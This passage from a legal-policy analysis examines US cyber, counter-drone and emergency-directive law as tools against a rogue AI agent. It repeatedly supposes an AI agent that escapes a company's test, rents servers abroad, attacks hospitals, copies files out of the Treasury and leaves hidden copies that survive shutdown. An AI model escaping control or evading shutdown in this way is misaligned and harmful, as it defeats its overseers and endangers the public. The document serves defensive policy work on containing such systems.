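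Under the amended statute, 10 U.S.C. 394, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity if the president or the defense secretary authorized it and it serves one of several listed purposes, such as defending against attacks or malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States. The operation therefore needs no covert-action finding. The armed services committees oversee such activities however secret they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*.

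A less noticed edit matters more for rogue AI. The original 2015 provision covered operations in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power. The 2018 version covers operations "to defend the United States and its allies, including in response to" such activity, so activity by a foreign power is now only one example of what the section covers. The military could plausibly rely on it against software with no state behind it. But the section applies only "when appropriately authorized" and by its own terms does not authorize any specific operation, so it confirms the power without settling who may use it or when.

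### The trigger in section 1642

Section 1642 of the same defense act is closer to a standing authorization. The National Command Authority (the president and the defense secretary) must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against "the Government or people of the United States in cyberspace." It may then authorize the secretary, acting through Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat, and deter such attacks."

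The authority applies only if the attacker is one of the four states, so responders need to know who is behind the activity as well as what it is doing. It also requires a campaign, and a single attack would not qualify, however severe. Because the campaign must be "ongoing," the authority should lapse when the campaign ends, although the section gives no test for when that has happened.

The section uses "attacks" broadly. It expressly includes attempts to influence American elections, which can consist of false posts from invented people. Few lawyers would call that a use of force. The threshold is therefore lower than the military's tests of hostile act and hostile intent, because the section relies on the number and persistence of the attacks rather than their severity.

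The section leaves the decision to the National Command Authority, which "may authorize" the secretary to act. Cyber Command therefore cannot start on its own, even while Russian hackers are inside an American network. The section saves time later, because one determination can support many operations against the same campaign. That suits a government watching a rival for months, but it would help much less when a response has to start within minutes of a new threat appearing.

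Congress has since passed two related provisions, both printed in the notes to section 394.

| Law | Who decides | Against whom | What they must be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1642 (2018) | President and defense secretary | Russia, China, North Korea, Iran | Campaign of cyberattacks on the US government or people |
| Section 1511 (2022) | President | Any foreign power | Campaign of cyberattacks on the US government or critical infrastructure |
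| Section 1505 (2023) | Defense secretary, in support of other agencies | Mexican transnational criminal organizations | Smuggling, trafficking or other illegal activity across the southern US border |

The 2022 law drops the list of countries but protects fewer victims. The 2023 law does not require a state to be involved or a cyberattack to have occurred. Congress is therefore willing to authorize military cyber operations against private groups, but it still defines the targets by who they are.

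### Operations since 2018

General Paul Nakasone, who had led the task force against ISIS, took over Cyber Command in May 2018. He set up a similar team, the Russia Small Group, to counter Russian interference in elections, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020). In February 2019, the Washington Post reported that on the day of the November 2018 midterms, Cyber Command had cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that posed as Americans online. Trump told the paper in 2020 that he had authorized the operation himself. If so, the new system's best-known success may not have been a delegated decision.

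In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an airstrike but approved a cyberattack on the Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times later reported that the cyberattack had wiped out a database the Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

The third well-known case most closely resembles action against a rogue AI system. TrickBot was a network of at least a million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and deliver ransomware. In autumn 2020, someone sent those computers a false update that changed the address they received commands from to one that pointed back to themselves, which cut them off from the criminals' servers. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, identified Cyber Command as the source. The criminals soon began to rebuild the network.

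TrickBot's operators were Russian speakers, but there was no public finding that the Russian state ran the network. Section 1642 was therefore a poor fit, and Cyber Command presumably relied on other authority, perhaps a delegation under NSPM-13. The infected machines belonged to ordinary people and businesses, who could still use them. An instruction that cuts malicious software off from its controller is a fairly gentle remedy for the machine's owner, but it might have no effect on an AI agent that plans its own next steps.

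Most of Cyber Command's publicized work abroad consists of "hunt-forward" missions, in which a team travels to another country at its government's invitation and searches its networks for intruders. Nakasone told Congress in March 2023 that teams had deployed 40 times to 21 countries since 2018 and worked on 59 networks. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, reported 22 missions in 17 countries for 2023 alone. Because the host consents, these missions avoid the hardest question of authority, so their growing number is weak evidence for the benefits of NSPM-13.

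More recently, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly credited Cyber Command with supporting the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The president had ordered both operations, and the command's work was one part of each.

### Evidence on speed, deterrence and escalation

Cyber Command became more active. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) quotes one official who could count the operations of the previous decade or so on "less than two fingers," and cites a member of Congress who said there had been no offensive operation in five years. Nakasone told the Senate in 2021 that his command had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. These counts are not quite comparable, because Nakasone's may have included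 milder work than the earlier officials had in mind.

Delegation probably helped, but in May 2018 Cyber Command also became a full combatant command and its 133 teams reached full strength. Without approval times from before and after August 2018, nobody outside government can separate the effect of the new rules from that of the larger force. Even far faster approval might not help much against a rogue system. Cutting approval from six weeks to two days would transform a campaign against ISIS, but the AI agent in the Argentine healthcare network needed only 17 minutes to reach the scrambled passwords.

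Whether the operations made the country safer depends partly on their purpose. Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, which keeps its teams in continuous contact with adversaries in and near their own networks. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who helped develop the doctrine, explain its reasoning in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Deterrence threatens a punishment that the other side can avoid by holding back. They argue that nobody holds back in cyberspace, because everyone is connected, new weaknesses appear constantly, and many small thefts can add up to a strategic gain without starting a war. In their view, a country that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will lose a little every day. It should instead find and close off an adversary's opportunities first, which requires commanders who can act before it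 is too late to do so.

They also argue that the contest has tacit limits. States have mostly kept their operations below the level of armed conflict because they gain the most there at an acceptable risk, so frequent small operations need not lead to large ones.

Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, questioned this in a 2019 article in the Journal of Cybersecurity. Pressure on an adversary may reduce its attacks or provoke more of them, and the doctrine offers no reliable way to predict which. An American team inside a Russian network may think it is defending the United States, while the Russians think it is preparing an attack. Each side then takes the other's response as proof of hostility. Healey sensibly recommends that a government adopting this approach decide beforehand what evidence would show that it is failing.

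The record since then doesn't clearly support either side. Russian intelligence broke into several federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software in 2020, two years after persistent engagement began. In 2023 American agencies and Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had gained access to US infrastructure. These intrusions are evidence against the claim that persistent engagement would deter attacks. The doctrine's defenders can reply that they promised something else, but section 1642 itself lists deterrence as a goal. Their theory would also be hard to refute if they blamed every successful attack on too little engagement.

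So far they have the stronger argument on escalation. No publicly known American cyber operation since 2018 has led to a war or to a much more severe, openly acknowledged cyberattack in return. But only a handful of cases are public, and officials had reason to talk about the ones that went well. These cases also provide little evidence about rogue AI. A runaway program has no reputation to defend and no government to order retaliation, so an operation against it could escalate mainly by damaging a third country's computers or by being mistaken for an attack on the country that hosts them.

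### Why a list of four states does not cover a rogue AI

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test, rents servers in several countries and starts breaking into hospitals. Section 1642 would not apply, because none of the four states is conducting the campaign. It still would not apply if some of the servers were in Russia, since hosting an attack is different from carrying it out. Responders might also not know for days whether a person was directing the agent, and no one may act under the section until they do.

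In 2022 Congress replaced the list with "any foreign power," which still would not cover an AI agent acting on nobody's behalf. The law uses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's definition of a foreign power, which covers governments and the entities they control, foreign political organizations, international terrorist groups and groups spreading weapons of mass destruction. An AI agent working for one of these might be covered. Adding "rogue AI systems" to the list would still leave a gap, because both provisions authorize action only in foreign cyberspace and many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States.

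A drafter could borrow more from the emergency clause of PPD-20. The clause applied when harm was imminent, so it could have covered an attack before anyone knew whether a state, a criminal or a program was behind it. It also limited the response and required a prompt report to the president. Its threshold of death or lasting national damage would be too high for a step as mild as disconnecting a rented server, so the drafter would need a lower threshold for such steps.

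The drafter would also have to move the decision below the defense secretary, who received the authority in 2018 according to Ney's description in the public record. To allow action against an agent that changes servers within minutes, the secretary would have to approve the conditions in advance and let the duty officer determine whether they are met. The intelligence agencies should raise their objections before the secretary approves those conditions. If they can still halt each operation, as they did in 2016, the duty officer will have to wait for a meeting of the Principals Committee.

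## Lifting the laws that forbid the action: the counter-drone statutes

A duty officer who has authority to delete a rogue agent may still commit a crime by deleting it. Police and security agencies have already faced this problem with drones. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down could count as aircraft sabotage. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) also notes that intercepting the signals between a drone and its operator may violate the wiretap laws, and that jamming or hacking the drone may violate laws that protect communications systems, satellites and computers.

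Local police also had little guidance. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) calls the Justice Department's analysis of the problem "cursory and flawed" and says the department refused for years to clarify it.

Congress responded by exempting the Defense Department in 2016, the Homeland Security and Justice departments in 2018, and state and local police in December 2025.

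### The 2018 law, clause by clause

*Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, 6 U.S.C. 124n, covers the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. It opens with the exemption, which is the word "notwithstanding" followed by a list of laws.

| Law lifted | What it protects against | Counter-drone action it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 46502 | Aircraft piracy | Taking control of a drone in flight |
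| 18 U.S.C. 32 | Destruction of aircraft | Shooting a drone down |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030 (the CFAA) | Unauthorized access to computers | Breaking into a drone's software |
| 18 U.S.C. 1367 | Interference with satellites | Disrupting a drone's satellite link |
| 18 U.S.C. chapter 119 | Wiretapping | Reading the operator's commands |
| 18 U.S.C. chapter 206 | Secret recording of signaling data | Logging a drone's signals to trace the operator |

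The law lets an agency track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt its control, take control of it, confiscate it, or use "reasonable force, if necessary," to disable or destroy it. The exemption covers only these six actions. For example, the agency may intercept the communications that control the drone, but it would need an ordinary wiretap order to listen to the operator's phone calls.

The 2018 version allowed action against drones that posed a "credible threat" to the safety or security of a covered facility or asset. Under the earlier text in the U.S. Code, each department defined that phrase for itself, in consultation with the transportation secretary. A credible threat is easier to find than hostile intent because it doesn't require expecting an imminent use of force, so a drone carrying phones into a prison could qualify.

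A covered facility has to be in the United States and relate to a listed federal mission, such as guarding the president, the border or a federal prison. The departments can also protect a mass gathering if a governor requests it, for a limited time and in a limited place. With a few exceptions, officials must first assess whether the site is a high-risk target. They must also consider the danger to bystanders, including whether the site is in a populated area and whether their equipment could interfere with wireless communications. Because officials do this work in advance, they have less to decide when a drone appears.

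The departments must also "coordinate" with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when a counter-drone action might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace, but the law doesn't define the word or give the FAA a veto. They must delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless they need them for an investigation, a lawsuit or a continuing security operation, or another law requires keeping them.

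### Broad and narrow exemptions

The Defense Department's authority, 10 U.S.C. 130i, permits much the same six actions to protect listed military missions, such as nuclear deterrence and missile defense. It also lets people claim compensation for injury, death or lost property.

The defense secretary defines the "threat" that triggers this authority, again in consultation with the transportation secretary. The Department of Defense's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on counter-drone policy, says the criteria now include unauthorized surveillance. The department can adapt the definition to new tactics, but it can also broaden its own authority this way without a vote in Congress.

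Both laws now lift only a fixed list of statutes. An older version of 130i in the U.S. Code lifted "any provision of title 18," which contains most federal crimes. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which lets the Energy Department protect nuclear sites, still lifts any provision of that title. An undated draft bill, the National Security Archive's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, would have given Homeland Security and Justice the same exemption.

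The broad version makes it less likely that a responder will break a law the drafters forgot. But title 18 also contains the laws against murder and against violations of people's rights by officials, and Congress had no reason to suspend those to stop a drone. The requirement that each action be necessary reduces this danger but does not remove it. A closed list makes Congress consider each law separately, but Congress may leave one out.

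### Nine short extensions

The 2018 authority was supposed to end after four years, but Congress repeatedly extended it. The notes to the U.S. Code list nine extensions between December 2022 and March 2025, one of which added only five weeks. The last expired on September 30, 2025, and the notes show no other before the new law of December 18. This suggests that the authority lapsed for eleven weeks, unless Congress passed a temporary measure that the notes omit.

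An expiry date is supposed to make Congress reconsider a power. Extensions of a few weeks leave little time for that, and they make it hard for agencies to plan training and purchases. If the power lapses, the exemption protecting the people who use it ends too, so an officer who jams a drone the next day may be committing a felony.

The 2025 law set longer terms. The Defense Department's authority now ends on December 31, 2030, that of Homeland Security and Justice on September 30, 2031, and that of state and local police on December 31, 2031. A law on rogue AI would need a term of similar length and a clause letting responders finish any operation under way when the authority expires.

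### State and local police

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the 2026 defense authorization act, loosened the conditions for federal action against drones. Homeland Security and Justice may now act when "necessary to enforce the law, protect the public, or to mitigate a credible threat" to a covered facility. Read literally, this wording no longer requires an agent who is enforcing the law to find a credible threat.

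State, local, tribal and territorial agencies must find that a drone poses a threat, but the threat can be to "people, facilities, and assets" almost anywhere. Congress instead put most of the limits on the officers and their equipment. The officers need federal certification, and the equipment must be on a federal list of authorized technologies.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes two levels of certification. An officer can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators. To disrupt, take over or destroy a drone, an officer must train in person at an FBI center in Alabama. An officer with only the online certificate may not do these things even in an emergency. By July 1, 2026, the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

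The interim rule also requires an agency that plans to disable drones to notify the FBI at least 30 days before the operation and submit a signed plan at least seven days before. The agency must tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating its equipment, or as soon as practical. It must also report, within 48 hours, any drone it disables or confiscates. Knowingly skipping the required federal coordination can bring a fine of up to $100,000 or suspension of the authority.

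Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a football match, but no one can give notice of an unexpected threat. Prisons and infrastructure sites can prepare for such threats by getting a standing plan approved for up to 365 days. A national response team for rogue AI would need a similar standing approval.

### The law that Congress left out

Neither list of lifted laws includes the Communications Act. Section 301 of that act requires permission to transmit by radio, and section 333 bans willful interference with licensed or government radio communications. The omission mattered less while only federal agencies could disable drones, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) holds that section 333 does not apply to the federal government. It became a serious problem once Congress gave local police that power, because many counter-drone systems jam radio signals.

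The FCC's staff tried to fix the omission on July 2, 2026. *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) gave local agencies temporary permission to transmit and waived parts of the commission's rules. The permission lasts 180 days, so unless it is renewed it will end in late December, five years before the police lose their authority under the SAFER SKIES Act. The staff separately ruled that officers acting under the act have "derivative immunity" from section 333, meaning that the federal government's protection extends to them.

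CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, challenged both decisions in August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) summarizes its arguments. CTIA says that the FCC cannot create an exemption that Congress declined to give. It also argues that derivative immunity protects only agents of the federal government, but the interim rule describes local police as acting independently.

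The FCC has a fair reply, because the SAFER SKIES Act expressly permits "interfering" with the radio signals that control a drone, and Congress probably didn't mean to authorize jamming while leaving it illegal. But Congress listed the laws it was lifting, and section 333 isn't among them. An officer facing a drone shouldn't have to guess which argument a court would accept.

The drafters of an AI statute could reduce this risk by asking every department which of its laws the permitted actions might break. They could also add a narrow clause lifting any other federal statute to the extent that it directly forbids one of those actions.

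### The 2026 World Cup

Officials used counter-drone powers heavily during the World Cup, held from June 11 to July 19. By the halfway point they had counted 1,139 drone detections at World Cup sites in the United States and more than 300 "mitigations," all without force, according to Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026). Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reported that the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones by July 15 and had seized more than 700 by the end of the tournament. FBI Director Kash Patel said there had been no major security incidents.

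The exemption has to cover computer crimes because one tool available to police works by breaking into a stranger's computer. FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026) describes the tool, a system from the company Sentrycs that hacks into a drone, takes control and lands it. Landing a drone this way is less likely to hurt someone than shooting it down over a crowd.

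The published counts don't show how many of the drones were dangerous or how often the countermeasures disturbed other people's equipment. They also show little about the new local powers, because the rule for local police took effect only on July 1, and before then the FBI had deputized local officers to work on its own counter-drone task forces.

### El Paso: what "coordinate" means

In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, fired a military laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, at what it thought was a cartel drone. An official told NPR that the Pentagon had given permission (Michigan Public, 2026). Several news reports said the target was a party balloon. On the night of February 10 the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, but lifted it within hours.

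Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to "a cartel drone incursion," according to Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026). Unnamed officials instead blamed a clash between agencies over the laser, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). DW reported that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on February 20, but that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

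The dispute reached the Senate on February 26. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, testified that 130i requires the department to coordinate with the FAA but "does not require approval," according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). He said the two agencies had shared technical data for 14 months and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before the laser was fired. Senator Tim Kaine cited reports that the notice came only minutes beforehand. Ditlevson said he was confident the problem would not recur.

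That same day, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The FAA closed the airspace there too.

Ditlevson was probably right about the text of 130i. If the transportation secretary warns that the Pentagon's methods would endanger civil aviation, the defense secretary must consult on reducing the danger, but the law sets no minimum notice period and gives nobody the power to halt the action. The FAA could only use its own power to close airspace, which in El Paso meant grounding flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people. 130i may also not have been the right law for the first incident, because it authorizes action by military personnel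 and the Pentagon's employees and contractors, and border agents did the firing. They would more naturally rely on 124n, which has its own duty to coordinate.

The agencies later worked out some of the missing rules. In April the FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement after a test in New Mexico, but they didn't disclose the safeguards, according to WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026). By September the Army was crediting the laser, by its own figures, with destroying 11 aircraft and cutting drone activity by 75 percent, according to Ryan's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (2026).

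An AI statute that told agencies only to "coordinate" would risk the same dispute. The statute should state how much notice a responder must give, which objections can stop the action and who settles a disagreement. Agencies would also need a shared, confidential register of the AI agents they run, or one department might delete another's agent, just as the military shot down the border agency's drone.

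### How far the form fits AI

A law on rogue AI could copy the structure of 124n by naming the agencies that may act, the actions they may take, the places they may protect and the laws that would not bar those actions. The list of laws would have to change. It would still include the CFAA and the wiretap laws but not the laws on aircraft, and the drafters would probably have to add the Stored Communications Act, which restricts access to messages and files held by online services. The constitutional limits on searches would still apply, because Congress cannot lift them by statute.

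The places where responders may act are harder to list for AI agents than for drones. A drone that threatens a stadium has to come near it, so officers can protect the stadium by acting in the air around it. An AI agent attacking a hospital may be running on computers a thousand miles away. Even if a statute listed the hospitals responders may defend, it would still have to specify whose computers they may enter.

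A rogue AI agent is also harder to identify than a drone. The drone laws use a physical definition from aviation law, under which an unmanned aircraft is one that nobody on board can control. No physical feature marks an AI agent as rogue, and the mistakes in Texas happened even with objects that people could see in the sky.

Finally, permission to use "reasonable force" would be far more dangerous in an AI statute than in a drone statute. A drone's owner has usually sent it to the place where officers stop it, but a rogue agent may be running on a bystander's server.

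## Ordering owners to disconnect: emergency directives to federal agencies

An owner can usually switch off a computer without breaking any law, so the simplest way to stop a program on someone else's server is to have the owner do it. The Department of Homeland Security can order federal civilian agencies to do this through binding emergency directives, which it issues through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). One directive gave agencies a single night to take compromised software off their networks.

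### The power in 44 U.S.C. 3553(h)

The homeland security secretary's power to issue emergency directives to federal agencies comes from section 3553(h) of title 44, printed in the United States Code's *Information Security* (2021). The secretary may use it in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that represents a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The secretary does not have to identify an attacker, so section 3553(h), unlike section 1642 of the 2018 defense act, could cover an AI system with no state behind it.

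The definition of "incident" also fits AI agents, because it includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules. An agent that gave itself extra permissions on an agency network would have caused an incident even before it damaged anything, but the secretary would still have to find that the threat was substantial.

The secretary sends the order to the agency's head. The order can require "any lawful action" in running a system that handles agency information, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. Because the action must already be lawful, the order doesn't exempt the agency from any other law. An exemption is rarely necessary, since an agency that disconnects its own server has the authorization that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires.

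The power does not cover national security systems, such as those that serve intelligence work, military command or weapons. It also excludes other systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies if a breach would cripple their missions.

The secretary must give the reasons for a directive, use the least intrusive means possible, state how long the directive will last, and keep that period as short as practicable. Congress receives a report each year. A separate statute delegates the power to CISA's director, so a directive doesn't need a cabinet member's signature.

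The limit on duration is weak in practice. The SolarWinds directive of December 2020 had no end date. It was to last until every agency had installed a patch that did not yet exist, or until CISA ended it some other way. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA retired ten older directives at once in January 2026 because agencies had finished the work or a standing directive now covered it.

### When a directive would be too slow

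Another clause, 3553(h)(3), lets Homeland Security act directly on agency traffic. The department has intrusion detection and prevention tools that monitor data entering and leaving agency networks and can block some of it. Agencies are normally responsible for their own security, but the secretary may use these tools despite that rule after finding that agency systems face an imminent threat, that a directive is not reasonably likely to produce a timely response, and that the threat outweighs any harm the tools might do.

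The department must write the procedures for this in advance and submit them to Congress. Before acting, the secretary must notify the director of the White House budget office and the head and chief information officer of each affected agency. He then has seven days to tell the relevant congressional committees what he did, why, and for how long.

The secretary cannot delegate this decision. That is a sensible check on a department interfering with another agency's network, but it can also delay the response. If the secretary cannot be reached when an AI agent starts copying files out of the Treasury, CISA's director can order the Treasury to disconnect but cannot use this clause to block the traffic. A drafter could name one deputy to act in the secretary's absence, much as the Pentagon did for hijacked airliners in 2001.

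### Three directives and their deadlines

| Directive | From discovery to order | From order to deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 21-01 (December 13, 2020) | One day after SolarWinds learned of the breach | Disconnect immediately and confirm by noon the next day |
| Ivanti, supplement to 24-01 (January 31, 2024) | Three weeks after public disclosure | About 48 hours to disconnect |
| Cisco firewalls, 25-03 (September 25, 2025) | About four months after Cisco began investigating | One day to check and update, five days to remove the oldest models |

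Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in Orion, a SolarWinds program that many agencies used to monitor their networks. SolarWinds had unknowingly sent out updates containing it since the spring of 2020, and learned of the problem on December 12. The next night, CISA's *ED 21-01* ordered agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down, and required each department's chief information officer to attest by noon the following day that this was done.

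Five days later CISA identified which versions contained the backdoor, and some of the versions it had ordered offline were clean. The first order was therefore too broad, which seems acceptable for an order issued overnight as long as someone corrects the mistake quickly.

Ivanti's Connect Secure devices let employees connect to an office network remotely. On January 10, 2024, the security firm Volexity disclosed that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in them. CISA issued its first directive on January 19, telling agencies to apply a temporary fix and look for intruders. Hackers found ways around the fix, so on January 31 CISA ordered agencies to disconnect all of these devices by the end of February 2. Agencies could reconnect a device only after resetting and updating it.

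That order probably should have come sooner. CISA later disclosed that hackers had used an Ivanti device to get into its own system for chemical-plant security between January 23 and 26, after the first directive but before the order to disconnect.

CISA's Cisco directive, *ED 25-03*, was more selective. Agencies had until the end of the next day to submit memory records from their internet-facing ASA firewalls, so that CISA could look for signs of a break-in. They had to disconnect any infected firewall from the network at once but leave it powered on, presumably to preserve evidence. They also had to remove models whose support from Cisco was ending by September 30. If an agency couldn't do so because of a critical mission, it could update the device and explain the problem to CISA.

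Cisco began investigating the attacks in May, so the delay before the order was far longer than the time agencies had to comply. Some of that delay may have been useful, because announcing the flaws before Cisco had updates ready would have shown other hackers where to look. Advance permission would not have shortened the investigation.

### What agencies did with the orders

Compliance is hard to judge from outside because much of the evidence comes from agencies' own reports, which can be wrong. In November 2025, CISA found that some Cisco devices marked "patched" were still running vulnerable software, according to *ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025* (TripleHelix, 2025), a forum moderator's repost of all or part of a notice.

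Installing the right patch was not always enough either. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* describes Firestarter, a backdoor that hackers placed on one civilian agency's device before the September patches. It survived the patching, and in March 2026 the hackers used it to reinstall another spying tool. An ordinary restart did not remove Firestarter, so someone had to cut the device's power.

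CISA found the backdoor by monitoring network traffic and updated the directive on April 23. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that agencies had one day to check their devices and until April 30 to hard-reset them. A copy left behind by a rogue AI agent could go unnoticed like the backdoor. An agency might truthfully report that it had shut down the agent it knew about while the copy kept running on another machine.

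### Faster and broader orders in 2026

CISA issued directive 26-03 on February 25, 2026, for Cisco equipment that connects offices over wide-area networks. Agencies had to list their affected systems by the end of the next day and update them by 5 p.m. on February 27, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026).

CISA can now require agencies to fix some urgent flaws without issuing a new emergency directive, because Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a standing order it issued in June, sets the conditions in advance. The order gives priority to flaws that hackers are already exploiting on internet-facing equipment and that would give them total control. On September 16 CISA added a flaw in Cisco's identity-management software to its public list of exploited flaws, which gave agencies until September 19 to fix exposed systems, according to MeriTalk's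 *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*. The directive works much like a standing authorization, since CISA made the general decision in June and only had to make a finding about the Cisco flaw in September.

Even a three-day deadline can be too long. In October, developers patched serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70 percent of websites. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said it saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them within 45 minutes of the announcement, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. CISA listed the flaws several days later, on October 26, and gave agencies until October 29 to patch them.

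Homeland Security has also used a 2018 supply-chain security law to order an AI company's products off federal networks. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) describes a July 24 order telling civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer's products immediately, because the department feared that data would reach the Chinese government. The order followed a recommendation from an interagency council, a slower process than 3553(h) requires, and agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. The order shows that the government can make its agencies stop using a model, but not that it could do so within an hour.

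### National security systems and NSPM-12

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar power over national security systems. The director may order an agency head to take any lawful action on such a system in response to a substantial threat, vulnerability or risk that is known or reasonably suspected. President Trump restated this power in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced a 2022 memorandum.

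NSPM-12 adds a looser trigger, "intelligence of adversary capability and intent to target" these systems, so the director can act on a warning before anyone finds a flaw or an intruder. An AI agent acting on no one's behalf might not count as an adversary with intent, but the ordinary trigger could still cover it.

The memorandum does not repeat the statute's requirements to use the least intrusive means and keep directives short-lived, but it forbids implementation measures that impede military or intelligence activities. That ban might prevent the director from disconnecting a system during an operation.

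Contractors run some of these systems. According to National Law Review, the memorandum lets a directive "flow directly" to a contractor without the contractor's consent. The memorandum's text seems narrower, because the director addresses the order to the head of an agency, who would then have to make the contractor comply.

### Private owners and the pipeline exception

CISA cannot use 3553(h) to make a private company disconnect equipment that has nothing to do with the government. After the Cisco directive, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* could only "strongly" recommend that water utilities follow the directive. The utilities did not have to report anything to CISA.

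The government has more influence over companies that want its business. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, sent directive 26-03 to every provider in its marketplace the same evening (FedRAMP, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). In April, FedRAMP (2026) told providers they "MUST" complete the steps in the updated firewall directive and report by April 29.

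Section 3553(h) covers only the part of a contractor's system that serves an agency. CISA could order an agency to cut off a rogue AI agent in the agency's own cloud account, but it could not order the cloud provider to remove the same AI agent from a bank's account, even if both accounts were on the same hardware.

Congress has given the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) more power over pipelines. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(l), TSA can issue a security directive without the usual notice and public comment if it must act immediately to protect transportation. The directive binds private owners, but it lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

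About three weeks after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA used this power to require owners of critical pipelines to report attacks within 12 hours and keep a cybersecurity coordinator on call at all times. It later extended the reporting limit to 24 hours. Further directives required owners to separate their office networks from the computers that control the pipelines, so that fuel could keep flowing if hackers got into the office network.

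Those directives mainly required owners to prepare for an attack. The ransomware had hit Colonial's business systems, but the company shut down the pipeline itself, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. Better separation between its business and pipeline systems might have let Colonial disconnect the infected computers without stopping the pipeline.

Congress could apply the same idea to cloud companies by requiring them to be able to isolate a single customer's programs quickly. Choosing which companies to cover would be harder than it was for pipelines, because TSA could notify the critical pipeline owners in advance, but a rogue agent might rent a server from almost any hosting company. Proposed shutdown orders to AI developers, which a later section examines, might not reach that server either.

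### The cost of disconnecting

On federal networks, emergency directives avoid much of the legal trouble that a rogue AI system would cause elsewhere. The government controls the machines, so it doesn't have to find a criminal or break into a bystander's server. It still needs time to detect the AI system, write the order and get someone to carry it out. Even the overnight SolarWinds deadline would be far too slow for an intrusion that takes minutes.

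A standing directive could remove one of those steps by requiring each agency's own security staff to cut off an agent whenever specified signs appear, without waiting for CISA. But disconnecting a system can hurt the people who rely on it. Agencies that shut down Orion lost a tool for monitoring their networks just as they were searching for spies. During the PHP emergency, CISA advised organizations that couldn't update to take the affected systems offline. For a public agency, those systems could include the website where people apply for benefits.

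The more a mistaken disconnection would cost, the more certain a responder should be before disconnecting a server. In the earlier example, a mistake cost only $10,000, and the threshold was about a 1 percent chance that the agent was rogue. If the server pays benefits and a mistaken outage costs $500,000, the threshold rises to about 33 percent, assuming that leaving a rogue agent connected still costs $1 million. A directive that set the same threshold for both servers would either interrupt benefits too readily or leave too many rogue agents running.

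An exception for critical services, like the one in the Cisco directive, avoids the outage but leaves the suspect system in use. It would be safer to require and test a fallback in advance, such as a second model or staff who can do the work by hand. A fallback matters most for operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery, because disconnecting one without a working manual control could stop a pump or a ventilation system along with the agent. Federal auditors say agencies have not met security requirements for these systems (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*).

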